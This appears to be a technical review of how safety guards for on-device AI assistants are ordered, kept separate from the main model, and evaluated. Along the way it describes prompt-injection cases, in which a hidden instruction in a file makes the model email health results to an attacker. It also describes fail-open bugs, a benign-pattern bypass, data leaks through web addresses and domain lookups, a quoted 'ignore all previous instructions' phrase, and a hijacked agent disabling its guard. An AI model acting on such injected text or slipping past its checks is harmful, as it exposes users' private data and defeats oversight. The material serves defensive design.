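1. Hide the value if it has no reliable source, the task doesn't support it or the tool shouldn't receive it.
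2. Keep the value if it has a known source, the task needs it and the tool may receive it without a question.
3. Otherwise, hold the value on the device until the user approves it.

Fu and Fu tested this with four cloud models on 120 artificial tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. The rate of unauthorised release fell from 84% to 9% on everyday tasks and from 76% to 6% on high-risk ones. Instructing the main model to protect privacy reduced the rate on everyday tasks further, to about 4%, but task completion fell from 97% to about 75%. ArguShield kept completion at 97%, but this assumes that users approve every value the task needs, and real users might refuse some. The program also often chose a different action from the one in the researchers' labels, with an average F1 of about 62% on everyday tasks.

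### The order of checks

A sensible order is to apply hard rules first, then model scores, and to ask the user last.

Hard rules come first because they are exact and fast. In a log from SAFESHIELD, a pattern rule took less than a millisecond to reject a prompt that began "ignore all previous instructions". A harmless question took 917 milliseconds to go through the whole system.

The model scores the judgements that depend on a request's meaning. Policy code can check for danger first, because a blocked request needs no permissions or choice of model. It should check permissions before sensitivity, because the files that a task may open determine how private its data are. The choice between local and cloud models comes last and can use the cost rule from the previous section.

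The user should decide only what the rules and scores leave open. A "yes" from the user shouldn't override a hard rule set by someone else, such as a hospital's ban on sending patient files outside its network.

When checks disagree, *MAS-Guard* (2026) takes the most restrictive decision. From most to least restrictive, the options are to block, ask for confirmation, send feedback to the main model, or allow. This rule needs no extra model and always gives the same result for the same verdicts. But narrowing a permission and redacting a text don't conflict, so policy code should do both when both are needed.

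Chen and colleagues apply a similar order to the output of a single guard with 4 billion parameters. The guard gives a probability for each of three decisions: execute, ask and refuse. If "refuse" has the highest probability, the program refuses. Otherwise, it calculates:

q = probability of execute ÷ (probability of execute + probability of ask)

The program runs the action if q reaches a threshold and asks the user if it doesn't. For example, if the probabilities are 60% for execute, 30% for ask and 10% for refuse, q is about 0.67. The program would ask at a threshold of 0.68 but run the action at 0.50. Raising the threshold makes the guard ask more often, but no threshold can turn a refusal into permission. The best balance between the two kinds of mistake came at a threshold of 0.78 for a password store and 0.38 for a help-desk service.

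On 1,436 test actions, mostly in office software, the guard chose correctly 91.0% of the time. The best general model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.7%, but it had not been trained for this task. The guard asked about roughly 5% of the actions it should have run, and ran roughly 5% of the actions it should have asked about. On an email service that was not in its training data, these error rates rose to 16.5% and 7.7%. Each check took 1.57 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, so it would probably take longer on a phone.

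### How false alarms add up

Each extra check can stop a harmless request by mistake. Suppose a guard has four checks, each with a 2% false positive rate, and any one of them can stop a request. If their mistakes are independent, the share of harmless requests that they flag is:

1 − 0.98⁴ = about 7.8%

Together, the four checks would wrongly flag about 78 of every 1,000 harmless requests. A task with three tool calls, each put through all four checks, would have about a 21.5% chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping the combined false positive rate for a single request at 2% would require a rate of about 0.5% for each check.

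The total depends on how often the checks make mistakes on the same requests, ranging from 2% with complete overlap to 8% with none. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured this overlap for seven safeguards around an older language model, Vicuna-7B. It used 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, so the rates are much higher than ordinary users would see.

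| Measurement | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Strictest safeguard alone | 39% |
| At least one safeguard, tested separately | 60% |
| Estimate if mistakes were independent | 81% |
| All seven running together | 83% |

The safeguards' mistakes overlapped when each ran alone, but the combined system still refused more requests than an estimate that assumed independent mistakes had predicted. Some safeguards changed the main model's instructions or prompt, and together they caused refusals that none of them caused alone. Separate tests can therefore underestimate the combined system's false alarms, so a developer has to test the assembled system.

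False alarms do less harm when checks can trigger milder actions than blocking. If a sensitivity check wrongly flags a recipe, the phone can answer with its local model, and the user may not notice. If every check can only block, each false alarm leaves the user without an answer.

### SAFESHIELD

SAFESHIELD is a safety system for small language models, built by Zhou and colleagues from existing kinds of detector to study how separate decisions should work together. It makes four decisions about each request:

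| Decision | How the system makes it | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Compares the request with harmless and harmful patterns, and runs a small model that detects attempts to manipulate the main model | Admit or reject |
| Routing | Finds similar example requests, then uses a language model to identify the user's intent | A set of handling instructions |
| Evidence | Searches a document collection for relevant passages | Answer with or without passages |
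| Release | Checks the answer for harmful content, consistency across repeated answers, and agreement with the passages | Release or block |

The system links these decisions in three ways. The first is gating, in which a rejection stops all later steps. As described earlier, the system intercepted far fewer harmful prompts without gating, when it recorded a rejection but carried on. It refused nearly the same share of harmless prompts either way (10.0% with gating and 9.5% without).

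Real software can have the same fault. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 open-source AI agents. One of them, Skyvern, controls a web browser. Its policy check correctly denied a click, but the code that carried out clicks never read the decision.

In policy conditioning, an earlier decision determines which rules apply at a later step. For example, if the routing step detects a risk of self-harm, the main model receives instructions for handling the conversation. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this link separately.

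Evidence sharing gives the release check the same passages that the main model used. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 200 questions by withholding the passages from the release check alone. Release accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, and the share of answers that the system blocked rose from 5.5% to 34.0%. About 96% of the released answers still agreed with the passages. Withholding the passages therefore mainly caused the system to block good answers, because the check no longer had the text that supported them. A phone guard could make the same mistake if it checked the email to Dr Lee without the user's original sentence.

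#### Results for the whole system

Zhou and colleagues also built a test of 600 cases, about 80% of them from public collections. SAFESHIELD handled 498 correctly, or 83%.

| Type of case | Handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Harmful or manipulative requests | 195 of 240 (81%) |
| Unsafe answers | 84 of 120 (70%) |
| Questions likely to produce false answers | 102 of 105 (97%) |
| Answers that depend on documents | 75 of 90 (83%) |
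| Harmless requests | 42 of 45 (93%) |

Another experiment tested the system with whole stages removed, using 400 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public test. The attack success rate was 0.25% for the full system, 6.75% without the input check, and 16.5% without the input and output checks. Removing only the output check made no difference, so the input check provided most of the protection against these direct requests. The experiment didn't measure how useful the output check is when a harmless question leads to a harmful answer.

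In a test on 400 prompts, half of them harmful, SAFESHIELD blocked 88.0% of the harmful prompts, compared with 69.0% for the main model alone. But it also blocked 10.5% of the harmless ones, compared with 1.5% for the main model alone.

#### The benign-pattern rule

At the admission step, SAFESHIELD immediately admits any request that matches a pattern for harmless questions, even if a harmful pattern or the detection model would have rejected it. This reduces false alarms, but the rule is questionable because attackers can write requests to match the harmless patterns. If a pattern accepts anything that begins "What is the capital of", an attacker could put a malicious instruction after an ordinary geography question.

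How serious this is depends on how narrow the patterns are. SAFESHIELD blocked 104 of 107 disguised prompts, but these used surface changes such as altered spelling, familiar jailbreak framings and translations, and weren't designed to imitate the harmless patterns. The release check might catch a harmful answer later, but a phone can't take back an email it has already sent. A safer design would require the harmless pattern to match the whole request and would still apply the hard rules. A match could then raise the score needed for the detection model to reject the request.

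SAFESHIELD answered single questions and made no decisions about permissions or tool calls. Its experiments show that the links between decisions matter, but not how well a full guard would combine all four judgements on a phone.

### When the guard gives no answer

A guard can run out of time, crash or return output that the policy code can't read. The policy code can then block the request (fail closed) or let it through (fail open).

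*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a cloud-based guard for coding assistants that fails closed, meaning that a prompt is blocked if the guard takes longer than 10 seconds, the connection fails, or the reply contains no recognisable decision. The researchers argue that leaked data can't be recovered, while a false alarm only inconveniences the user. Cloudflare's cloud service also blocks a request if its guard doesn't respond and the customer has set at least one hazard category to "block", according to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*.

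Unreadable replies can be common. In the PolicyGuard test, only 89.9% of the guard's 927 replies were in the correct format, and the program used a backup method to recover decisions from the rest. Without it, failing closed would have blocked about one prompt in ten for formatting mistakes alone. A guard that picks from fixed options avoids most of this problem.

Developers can also make a guard fail open by accident. Weng and colleagues found an optional safety check in Google's coding assistant, Gemini CLI, that uses a model to decide whether to allow a tool call, deny it or ask the user. The code allows the call if the reply is empty, if it can't interpret the reply or if the request to the model fails. Two later checks would have failed closed after an error, but they never receive one because the earlier code has already turned it into an ordinary "allow". STORM, a research tool, uses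 a model to judge whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a lowercase "no" counts as approval.

Weng and colleagues counted 146 cases of this kind of fault in 30 of the 40 agents. They judged 23 to be technically exploitable, but fixing the failure handling would have made only one of those attacks harder and stopped none completely. Failing open is therefore a common weakness, but it doesn't usually decide whether an attack succeeds.

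Failing closed also has risks. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) points out that an attacker can stop a system from working by cutting its connection to its checking service. An on-device guard needs no connection, but an attacker might still crash it with a huge message or a malformed file.

The better choice depends on what could go wrong. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes failing closed for high-risk actions and allows lower-risk ones to fail open if the system logs them. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which concerns robots, approves a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping and asking a person for help. A phone could use similar rules:

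| Action | If the guard fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Set a timer | Allow it | It is easy to undo and reveals nothing |
| Explain the blood test results | Use the local model | The results stay on the phone, although nothing screens the answer |
| Send private text to a cloud model | Don't send it | The phone can't take the text back |
| Email a file or delete photos | Hold the action and ask the user | A mistake may be permanent |
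| Call emergency services | Allow it | A delay could cost a life |

If the guard crashes, the policy code gets no risk rating for an action, so the developer has to classify the tools in advance. Tools must also run only through the policy code. Otherwise, a crash could let the main model's proposed action run unchecked.

### What to ask the user

A guard may also return a valid answer with low confidence, for example when it gives two options nearly equal probabilities. Retrying is unlikely to resolve this uncertainty, though it may fix a crash.

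Asking the user helps only if the user can supply information the guard lacks, such as which Dr Lee they meant or whether they agree to share a file. It doesn't help much when the doubt is about the user's own intentions, because someone who wants a scam message will say it is for a harmless purpose. In those cases, policy code needs another response, such as refusing or giving a limited answer. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) includes a "warn" option, which is a useful answer with precautions that leaves out help that would enable harm.

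A good question includes the exact action and the reason for asking. "This action may be risky. Continue?" gives the user nothing to check. For the two doctors, the phone could show "Send Blood test March.pdf to Dr Anna Lee at City Clinic? You have two contacts called Dr Lee." The buttons could be "Send once", "Choose the other Dr Lee" and "Cancel". If the user doesn't answer, the phone should not send the email.

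The *SAFETY SENTRY* guard generates a reason for each decision and, when needed, a question for the user. Its output averages 78 tokens. On the same hardware, Llama Guard 3-8B generated three tokens in 0.15 seconds, about a tenth of the time *SAFETY SENTRY* took, but its label doesn't show the user what to check. A phone that generates 30 tokens per second would take about 2.6 seconds to produce 78 tokens.

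Policy code could avoid most of this delay by using a fixed question and filling in the file and recipient from the tool call. This is also safer, because a malicious web page might influence a question written by a model, for example by getting it to describe an attacker's address as "your doctor's new email", so the phone should show the address from the call.

Questions also have to be rare enough that permission fatigue doesn't stop people from reading them. PromptQL, a data-analysis software company, similarly warns that people reviewing automated decisions will approve everything if the queue is too large. It also suggests checking a sample of the confident decisions.

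### Decision records

A record of past decisions helps a developer or user see why the phone blocked an email or let a bad one through. SAFESHIELD records each decision, the rule or score behind it, the evidence used, the result and the time. It also records approvals, which matter because a missed attack looks like an ordinary approval at first. PromptQL recommends adding the versions of the model and the question, the probabilities, the threshold and anything a person did. With those details, a developer can tell whether a mistake came from the model or from a threshold that someone changed.

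Such a log needs its own privacy limits, because it can collect the information the guard is meant to protect. The sample records from SAFESHIELD include the user's full prompts. On a phone, a similar log could gather every message about illness, money or relationships in one file, even if the user had deleted the original conversations.

Removing the text helps but doesn't solve the problem. ArguShield's log lists the position of each value in a tool call, the labels behind the decision and the action taken. An entry showing that the phone hid a "diagnosis" field would still suggest that the user is ill. As with routing records, the pattern of decisions can reveal information even without the messages. Hashing also gives weak protection to short values such as phone numbers, because an attacker can hash every possible number and look for a match.

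A reasonable design would keep the log encrypted on the phone and leave out message text by default. It could store broad labels, such as "sensitive file, one recipient, user approved", and delete them after a few days. Developers would have less information to investigate mistakes. If a user wants to report a false alarm, the phone could show them the full record and let them remove details before sending it.

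## How is the guard kept separate from the model it supervises?

A guard is useful only if it can be right when the main model is wrong, and if the main model can't bypass the guard's decision. Developers can separate the two in five ways.

| What is separate | Failure it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Both models misjudge the same request because they are the same network | Memory for a second model and time to read the text again |
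| Inputs | Text that misleads the main model also misleads the guard | The guard may lack context and flag harmless actions |
| Process | A hijacked assistant switches off the guard or changes its verdict | Some delay, and extra software to pass messages between programs |
| Authority | The main model approves its own action or uses a tool without a check | Policy code has to handle every tool call, password and connection |
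| Update path | One faulty or malicious update breaks both models | The developer has to test more combinations of versions |

A design can have some of these kinds of separation without the others. For example, a guard with its own weights might still run inside the assistant's app, so an attacker who took over the app could replace every verdict with "safe".

### Sharing the main model's weights

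A guard that shares the main model's weights saves memory. *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) shares them by using an adapter. To get a verdict, the program switches on the adapter, and a small classification head gives the scores. The program switches the adapter off before the main model writes, so the guard doesn't affect the quality of the answers.

The paper reports that this design adds 100 to 1,000 times fewer parameters than earlier guards while maintaining accuracy. Compared with a separate guard of 1 billion parameters, it would add 1 to 10 million, or about 2 to 20 MB at 16 bits each. The design mainly saves memory, not time, because the device has to process the request once for the verdict and again for the answer.

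A later design from Alibaba, *PGuard* (2026), needs only one reading. It leaves the main model's weights unchanged and uses the numbers that the model calculates anyway:

1. As the main model processes each token, PGuard copies the list of numbers entering several of the model's layers.
2. It gives each layer a weight and adds the lists together. The weights add up to 1 and can change from token to token, because signs of danger may appear at different depths in the network.
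3. It combines the result with a summary of the earlier text.
4. Classification heads turn this into a probability for each kind of risk.

One version of PGuard keeps its summary as a running average:

new summary = α × current numbers + (1 − α) × previous summary

A small α makes the average change slowly, so older text influences it for longer. PGuard keeps several averages with different values of α. Another version uses a small recurrent network, which learns what to keep and what to replace. With a 9-billion-parameter main model, this version had an average F1 of 86.0% on harmful replies, compared with 79.5% for a version that kept no summary.

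The table compares the recurrent version with two separate guards of about 8 billion parameters each.

| Measure | PGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream | YuFeng-XGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, average F1 | 83.6% | 83.4% | 83.3% |
| Harmful replies, average F1 | 86.0% | 83.0% | 88.1% |
| Fixed sets of jailbreak prompts, average F1 | 93.7% | 90.1% | 97.2% |
| Harmless prompts that look harmful, wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
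| Ordinary harmless prompts, wrongly flagged | 3.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

Sharing the main model's calculations therefore lowered accuracy only slightly on these tests, although PGuard raised more false alarms on harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. PGuard can also check a reply while the main model is writing it. Of the unsafe replies it detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text, early enough to stop most of each reply.

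PGuard slowed text generation by 0.82% to 2.26% on a main model with 122 billion parameters. Alibaba measured this on data-centre graphics cards, and the smallest main model it tested had 8 billion parameters, too many for most phones. The memory saving on a phone is also uncertain. PGuard's own weights took up between 0.03 and 0.41 GiB per graphics card, and the upper figure is about the total size of Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4. A smaller main model would probably need a smaller add-on, but Alibaba didn't test one.

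A separate guard can also check a reply as it appears. *HaloGuard 2.0* puts a classification head on its own 800-million-parameter network, which reads the text from left to right. One pass gives a verdict after every token, without the guard writing a label each time. The device still has to run a second network, but the guard doesn't depend on how the main model interprets the text.

#### What sharing gives up

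If a user downloads a model that an attacker has tampered with, a shared guard can't be trusted either, because it reads that model's internal values. A separate guard such as LiteLMGuard avoids this problem.

Sharing also means that a phone maker that replaced the main model would have to retrain the guard before releasing the update, because Alibaba selects the layers and trains PGuard separately for each main model. The guard also needs the main model's internal numbers, which a phone doesn't have when the main model runs on another company's servers.

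However, a guard that shares weights with the main model doesn't always fail when the main model does. The main model may answer a disguised request even though its internal activations still contain signs that the request is harmful. PGuard's score on jailbreak prompts suggests that a classifier can often find those signs. The main model may also be much larger than any separate guard that would fit on the device, and so better at interpreting unusual languages or long conversations.

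### When both models miss the same request

Suppose the main model fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests and the guard misses 10%. The share that gets past both depends on how often they fail on the same requests:

share missed by both = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

p is the miss rate of each model, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that a miss by one model doesn't change the other's chance of missing, and a correlation of 1 means that they always miss the same requests. With p = 10% and ρ = 0.5, the chance that both models miss a request is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

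| Correlation | Missed by both, out of 10,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 550 |
| 0.53 | 577 |
| 0.67 | 703 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding the guard cuts misses by a little less than half. A developer who assumed independence would expect a 90% cut.

*Hidden Clones* (2026) compared the correct and incorrect answers of 17 models that interpret images and text. The average correlation was 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. By the paper's calculation, all 17 together had the statistical power of fewer than three independent models.

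Models also make correlated errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This shows that buying models from different companies doesn't make them independent, although the 0.77 can't be used directly in the formula above because it measures errors in numerical predictions.

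*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models share a developer or a base architecture, and when both are accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. Its early analysis suggests that switching to a different type of network may not be enough to prevent this.

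All four studies compared general models with each other. Measurements of the correlation between a guard and the main model it supervises are hard to find, so it is unknown which row of the table applies to a phone guard. A guard is trained differently from a chatbot and has a much simpler task, which could make their misses less similar. But many small guards and decision models start from the same few base models. HaloGuard 2.0, decider-2b and Strands Decider 2B all use Qwen models, and a phone's main model might also be a Qwen model.

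A developer can measure the overlap by collecting harmful requests that the main model answers and counting how many the guard misses. The SAFESHIELD results give a rough estimate. Of 400 harmful prompts, 66 succeeded when neither the input check nor the output check ran, and one succeeded when the input check ran. The input check therefore missed about 1.5% of the prompts on which the rest of the system failed. That is a good result, but the prompts were direct requests, and disguised ones might get past both models more often.

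A second guard can't catch harmful replies that the first one missed if it checks only what the first one flagged. Alibaba tested this arrangement by sending PGuard's flagged replies to a larger guard for review. The overall score on a jailbreak test rose from 95.16 to 96.72, entirely because the reviewer removed false alarms. On a set of ordinary requests, PGuard flagged just 0.215% of replies, so the review took little extra compute. But any harmful reply that PGuard didn't flag went straight to the user. To catch some of those, the reviewer would also need to check a sample of unflagged replies, or every reply that involves a risky tool.

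### What the guard should read

Two independent models can still make the same mistake if they both read the same misleading text. The choice of input for the guard matters most for tool calls, because the main model may also explain the action it proposes.

Suppose the blood test file contains hidden text saying the clinic requires a copy of all results at a second address. The main model then proposes a second email, with the explanation "Sending a copy to the clinic's records department, as required." A guard that reads this explanation might accept it, but one that reads only the user's request and the proposed call would find an unfamiliar address and no request for a copy.

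| Text the guard reads | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request and the proposed tool call | Most of the text an attacker could have written never reaches the guard | The guard can't tell where an address or amount came from |
| The same, plus the results of earlier tool calls | The guard can trace each detail to its source | The results may contain instructions aimed at the guard |
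| The same, plus the main model's explanation | The guard learns the reason for an unusual step | The main model can argue for its own action |

Giving the guard the narrowest input can cause false alarms. To book the follow-up, the main model might find the booking desk's address on the clinic's website and propose writing to it. The user never mentioned that address, so the call looks much like the injected one. The tool-call reviewer in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* had this problem.

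Policy code can give the guard the missing facts without passing on the text itself. For example, it could indicate that the booking address came from a web page on the clinic's site and that the other address appeared only inside a file. A short list of fixed labels, such as "user's message", "saved contact", "file" or "web page", gives an attacker little room to write a persuasive message to the guard.

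Explanations can still be useful if policy code limits their effect. For example, the guard could judge the call first without the explanation and then with it. The second verdict could at most turn a block into a question for the user. The phone would then show the user the actual recipient and file, so a false explanation wouldn't be enough to send the email.

Even the narrow input isn't completely safe, because the main model writes the tool call. The body of an email could contain the sentence "The user has already approved this message." Policy code should pass the recipient, subject and body to the guard as separate fields and check approvals in its own records.

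When the guard checks a reply, it has to read the main model's text because that is what it is judging. HaloGuard 2.0 reads a paragraph of policy, the user's prompt and the reply. Under that policy, a reply is unsafe if it begins with a refusal and then gives the harmful help anyway. Without that rule, the guard might classify such a reply as safe because of a few cautious words at the start.

### A separate process: NVIDIA OpenShell

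A guard that runs inside the same program as the assistant shares its weaknesses. If injected instructions lead the assistant to run a command that edits the program's files, that command could also remove the guard. NVIDIA makes this argument for OpenShell, its open-source software for running AI agents in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to the rest of the computer. OpenShell enforces its policy outside the agent, so even an agent controlled by an attacker can't override the policy.

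OpenShell runs on workstations and servers and is not a phone product. It is mostly policy code, but its documentation gives an unusually detailed account of how to separate an agent from its controls. As NVIDIA describes it, a program called the supervisor starts first and prepares the sandbox:

1. The supervisor limits which files the agent can open and removes privileges the agent doesn't need.
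2. It starts the agent as a restricted process.
3. It sends the agent's network traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the internet.
4. The proxy compares each connection with the policy and refuses it if no rule allows it.

An agent can't bypass the proxy by ignoring its network settings. The proxy is the only thing the agent can reach on the sandbox's isolated network, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*.

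#### What the rules can check

For each connection, the proxy checks which program is opening it and where it leads. It gets the program's identity from the operating system's kernel, the core software that controls every process, so the agent can't pass as a different program just by giving a false name. The proxy also calculates a hash of each program on first use and refuses the connection if the program changes later. This catches a program replaced during a session, but not one altered before it first ran.

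If the developer turns on closer inspection, the proxy can also check what the agent is asking a service to do. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* lists the details that a rule can match:

| Detail | Example for the blood-test request |
|---|---|
| Program | Only the assistant's email program may connect |
| Destination | Only the email provider's server |
| Method | Sending is allowed, deleting is not |
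| Path | Only the part of the service that sends messages |
| Tool name | Only the tool called "send_email" |

These rules would stop the assistant from uploading the results to an unknown website. They wouldn't stop the injected second email, because it uses the same program, server, method, path and tool as the email to Dr Lee and differs only in its recipient. OpenShell's rules for MCP, a common standard for connecting assistants to tools, can match a tool's name but not the recipient passed to it. A guard model or a rule inside the email tool would have to check the recipient.

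By default, OpenShell blocks connections to unlisted destinations. But if a developer adds detailed rules for a permitted destination, OpenShell only logs violations until the developer changes the setting from "audit" to "enforce". Until then, an assistant could still delete messages despite a rule against it. NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode to find mistakes in the rules and then switching to enforcement.

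The file restrictions have a similar weakness. If the computer's kernel doesn't support them, OpenShell by default gives a warning and starts without them. A stricter setting prevents it from starting in that case. A phone maker would need the stricter setting for health files, since few users would notice a warning in a log.

When an agent tries to reach a new destination, OpenShell blocks the connection and asks the user. An approval lasts as long as the sandbox exists, so approving a destination for one task also allows it for later ones. Such an approval is broader than the single-use permissions that the blood-test request needs.

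#### Which parts are rules and which are models

NVIDIA says that OpenShell's privacy router keeps sensitive information on the device with local models and uses cloud models only when the user's policy allows it. The documentation describes a router that receives requests from software in the sandbox at a special local address, replaces the login details, and forwards each request to a model configured in advance. It does not describe a model that judges the sensitivity of each request. NVIDIA's *Configure Inference Routing* explains that every sandbox on the same gateway, OpenShell's central control program, uses the same configured service.

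The router therefore follows the user's policy in the sense that the user chooses the model. If the user chooses a local model, blood test results and trivia questions both stay on the computer. If an agent calls an outside model directly, the request bypasses the router and only the network rules apply.

NemoClaw, a related NVIDIA project that installs OpenShell for always-on assistants, adds an optional router that does use a model. NVIDIA (2026) describes it as experimental. A small encoder based on Qwen3.5-0.8B estimates how likely each available model is to answer correctly, and the router picks the cheapest model whose estimate is within a set margin of the best, 20 percentage points by default. If the estimates were 90% for a large model and 75% for a cheaper, small one, the router would pick the small one.

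| Part | Rule or model? | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| File and process limits | Rules | What the agent can open and run |
| Proxy and policy engine | Rules | Which connections the agent can make |
| Privacy router | Rules | Sends requests to the configured model |
| NemoClaw's optional router | Model | Which model offers enough accuracy at the lowest cost |

None of these parts estimates how sensitive a request is. NemoClaw's example setup also sends requests to NVIDIA's servers whichever model the router picks. To keep only sensitive requests local, a developer would have to add a guard that classifies requests by sensitivity and connect its output to the routing.

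### Separate authority and other paths

Even a perfectly accurate guard can't stop a harmful action if the main model can reach the tool or the network by a path the guard doesn't check. Suppose a guard catches every harmful email but doesn't check the browser, which the model uses for one in five harmful actions. The guard would stop only 80% of harmful actions, and improving its accuracy couldn't raise that figure.

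Data can also leak through less obvious paths. An assistant that can't email a test result might put it in the address of a web page and open that page, which sends the result to the site's owner. NVIDIA's policy guide warns that a rule allowing any name under a given domain lets a program leak data by hiding it in the names it looks up. A guard that reads only the contents of messages would miss these leaks.

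The safest arrangement is to give the main model no direct access to tools, so that only policy code can run them. The guard doesn't need access either, because it only returns a verdict. Without that access, an injected instruction can only make it return a wrong verdict, and the hard rules may still block the action. If the guard could send email, an attacker would have a second way to send it.

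Keeping passwords and access keys away from the main model helps enforce this separation. OpenShell can keep keys out of an agent's reach and add them to a request only after the policy allows the request. On a phone, the assistant could propose an email without having the key to the email account. If the assistant found a way around the guard, the email provider would still reject its message.

The same limit should apply to the guard's settings. The main model shouldn't be able to change a threshold, mark a contact as trusted or write to the record of past approvals. Wu and colleagues follow this principle in their permission assistant, which the main model can't access directly. OpenShell lets an agent propose a change to its own policy, but the user decides whether to allow it.

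Policy code also has to run exactly the call that the guard checked. Otherwise, the guard could approve an email to Dr Lee, and another part of the program could change the recipient before sending it. One solution is to calculate a hash of the full call and store it with the approval. If the address or attachment changes after that, the hash no longer matches and the phone refuses to send the email.

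### Isolation on phones and computers

Android normally gives each app its own user ID, and the kernel stops one app from reading another's private files or memory. iOS also confines each app to its own sandbox. These barriers protect a guard that runs as a separate app or as part of the operating system, but not one that runs inside the assistant's app and shares its process and user ID.

On Android, an app developer who can't change the operating system can still run the guard as a service in an isolated process that has no permissions of its own. This suits a guard, which only needs to receive text and return a verdict. If a malformed file crashes the guard or lets an attacker take it over, the attacker gains very little access to the rest of the app. Isolation protects the guard less well, because the rest of the app still decides what to send it.

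Ordinary isolation depends on the kernel, and an attacker who controls the kernel can read or change any app's memory. Protected execution adds a barrier that the processor or a small, separate control program enforces. Some Android phones can run protected virtual machines, whose memory Android itself can't read. Windows offers enclaves that isolate part of a program in a similar way. The sealed area that Ang and Jiang announced for Android is meant to provide the same kind of protection.

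Apple's Secure Enclave is a separate processor, but it handles tasks such as protecting encryption keys and fingerprint data, not running language models. A guard in protected memory can also be slower, since it may not have access to the chip that speeds up AI models. It can't share memory with a main model outside the protected area, which rules out designs such as PGuard unless both models run inside it.

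Protected execution keeps the guard's weights and calculations intact, but the guard still depends on the text it receives. A compromised operating system could show the guard "Set a timer for ten minutes" and then send the blood test results somewhere else. It could also ignore the guard's answer. To prevent this, the protected area would have to control something the action needs, such as the key that decrypts the file or signs in to the email account. It would release the key only for the exact call the guard approved.

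### Separate updates

Guards need updates because scams and attack methods change. An update is also an opportunity for an attacker to install a fake guard. Signed updates prevent this in five steps:

1. The developer calculates a hash of the new model file.
2. The developer signs the hash with a private key that stays off users' phones.
3. The phone downloads the file and calculates the hash again.
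4. It checks the signature with a matching public key that it already has.
5. It installs the file only if the signature is valid and the version number is higher than the current one.

The version check stops an attacker from reinstalling an old guard with a known weakness, since the old file would still have a valid signature. Android and iOS verify app signatures, but an app that downloads its model separately has to check that file itself, because the app's signature covers only the original package.

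The signature should cover everything that affects the guard's verdict, including adapters, category definitions, thresholds and policy rules. An attacker who raised the blocking threshold from 90% to 100% could effectively disable the guard without changing its weights.

Separate updates also limit the damage from honest mistakes. If a new main model starts proposing riskier tool calls, the unchanged guard still applies the old standard. If a new guard blocks too many harmless requests, the developer can withdraw it and leave the main model in place. The phone should keep the guard's last working version for this purpose, as OpenShell's supervisor keeps its last working settings when an update fails. The developer can sign that version again under a higher number so that it passes the version check.

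A valid signature shows who released a file, not how well the guard works. A developer can sign a guard that misses most scams in Hindi, or one that worked well with last month's main model but not with this month's. Developers therefore need to test each new pair of versions, including on requests that the previous pair handled correctly. A separate guard creates more combinations to test than a shared one, because either model can change on its own, but a shared guard has to be replaced every time the main model changes.

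## How well do these guards perform under realistic conditions?

Risky requests may be even rarer on a phone than the 1 in 100 assumed earlier. Suppose a guard screens 10,000 requests, 50 of which are risky, and catches 90% of the risky ones. At a false positive rate of 8.4%, the rate of Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 in English, it raises 45 true alarms and about 836 false ones, so only about 5% of its alarms are correct. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, it raises about 50 false alarms, and about 47% of its alarms are correct.

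| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | F1 on a test that is half risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4% | 45 | 836 | 5% | 0.91 |
| 2% | 45 | 199 | 18% | 0.94 |
| 0.5% | 45 | 50 | 47% | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 45 | 10 | 82% | 0.95 |

The last column gives the F1 that the same guard would get on a balanced test, which has one harmless request for every risky one instead of the 199 on the phone in this example. With so few harmless requests, false alarms barely affect the score. Cutting the false positive rate from 2% to 0.5% removes three-quarters of the false alarms but leaves this F1 at 0.94.

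If r is the share of requests that are risky, the precision is:

precision = (r × recall) ÷ (r × recall + (1 − r) × false positive rate)

Developers rarely know r, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible values. It also suggests checking only the points where a mistake would matter most. Suppose all 50 risky requests are among 1,000 that send data or delete something. A guard that checked only those 1,000 would correctly flag 45 requests and, with a false-positive rate of 8.4%, wrongly flag about 80, for a precision of 36%.

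Many published tests don't reflect this problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of detectors that look for hijacked or abnormal assistants. In the tests that mixed normal sessions with attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the items. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share.

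Abbasi and his co-authors tested simple detectors at lower attack rates. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, so it would usually rank an attacked session above a harmless one. But if 2% of sessions were attacked, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every true one.

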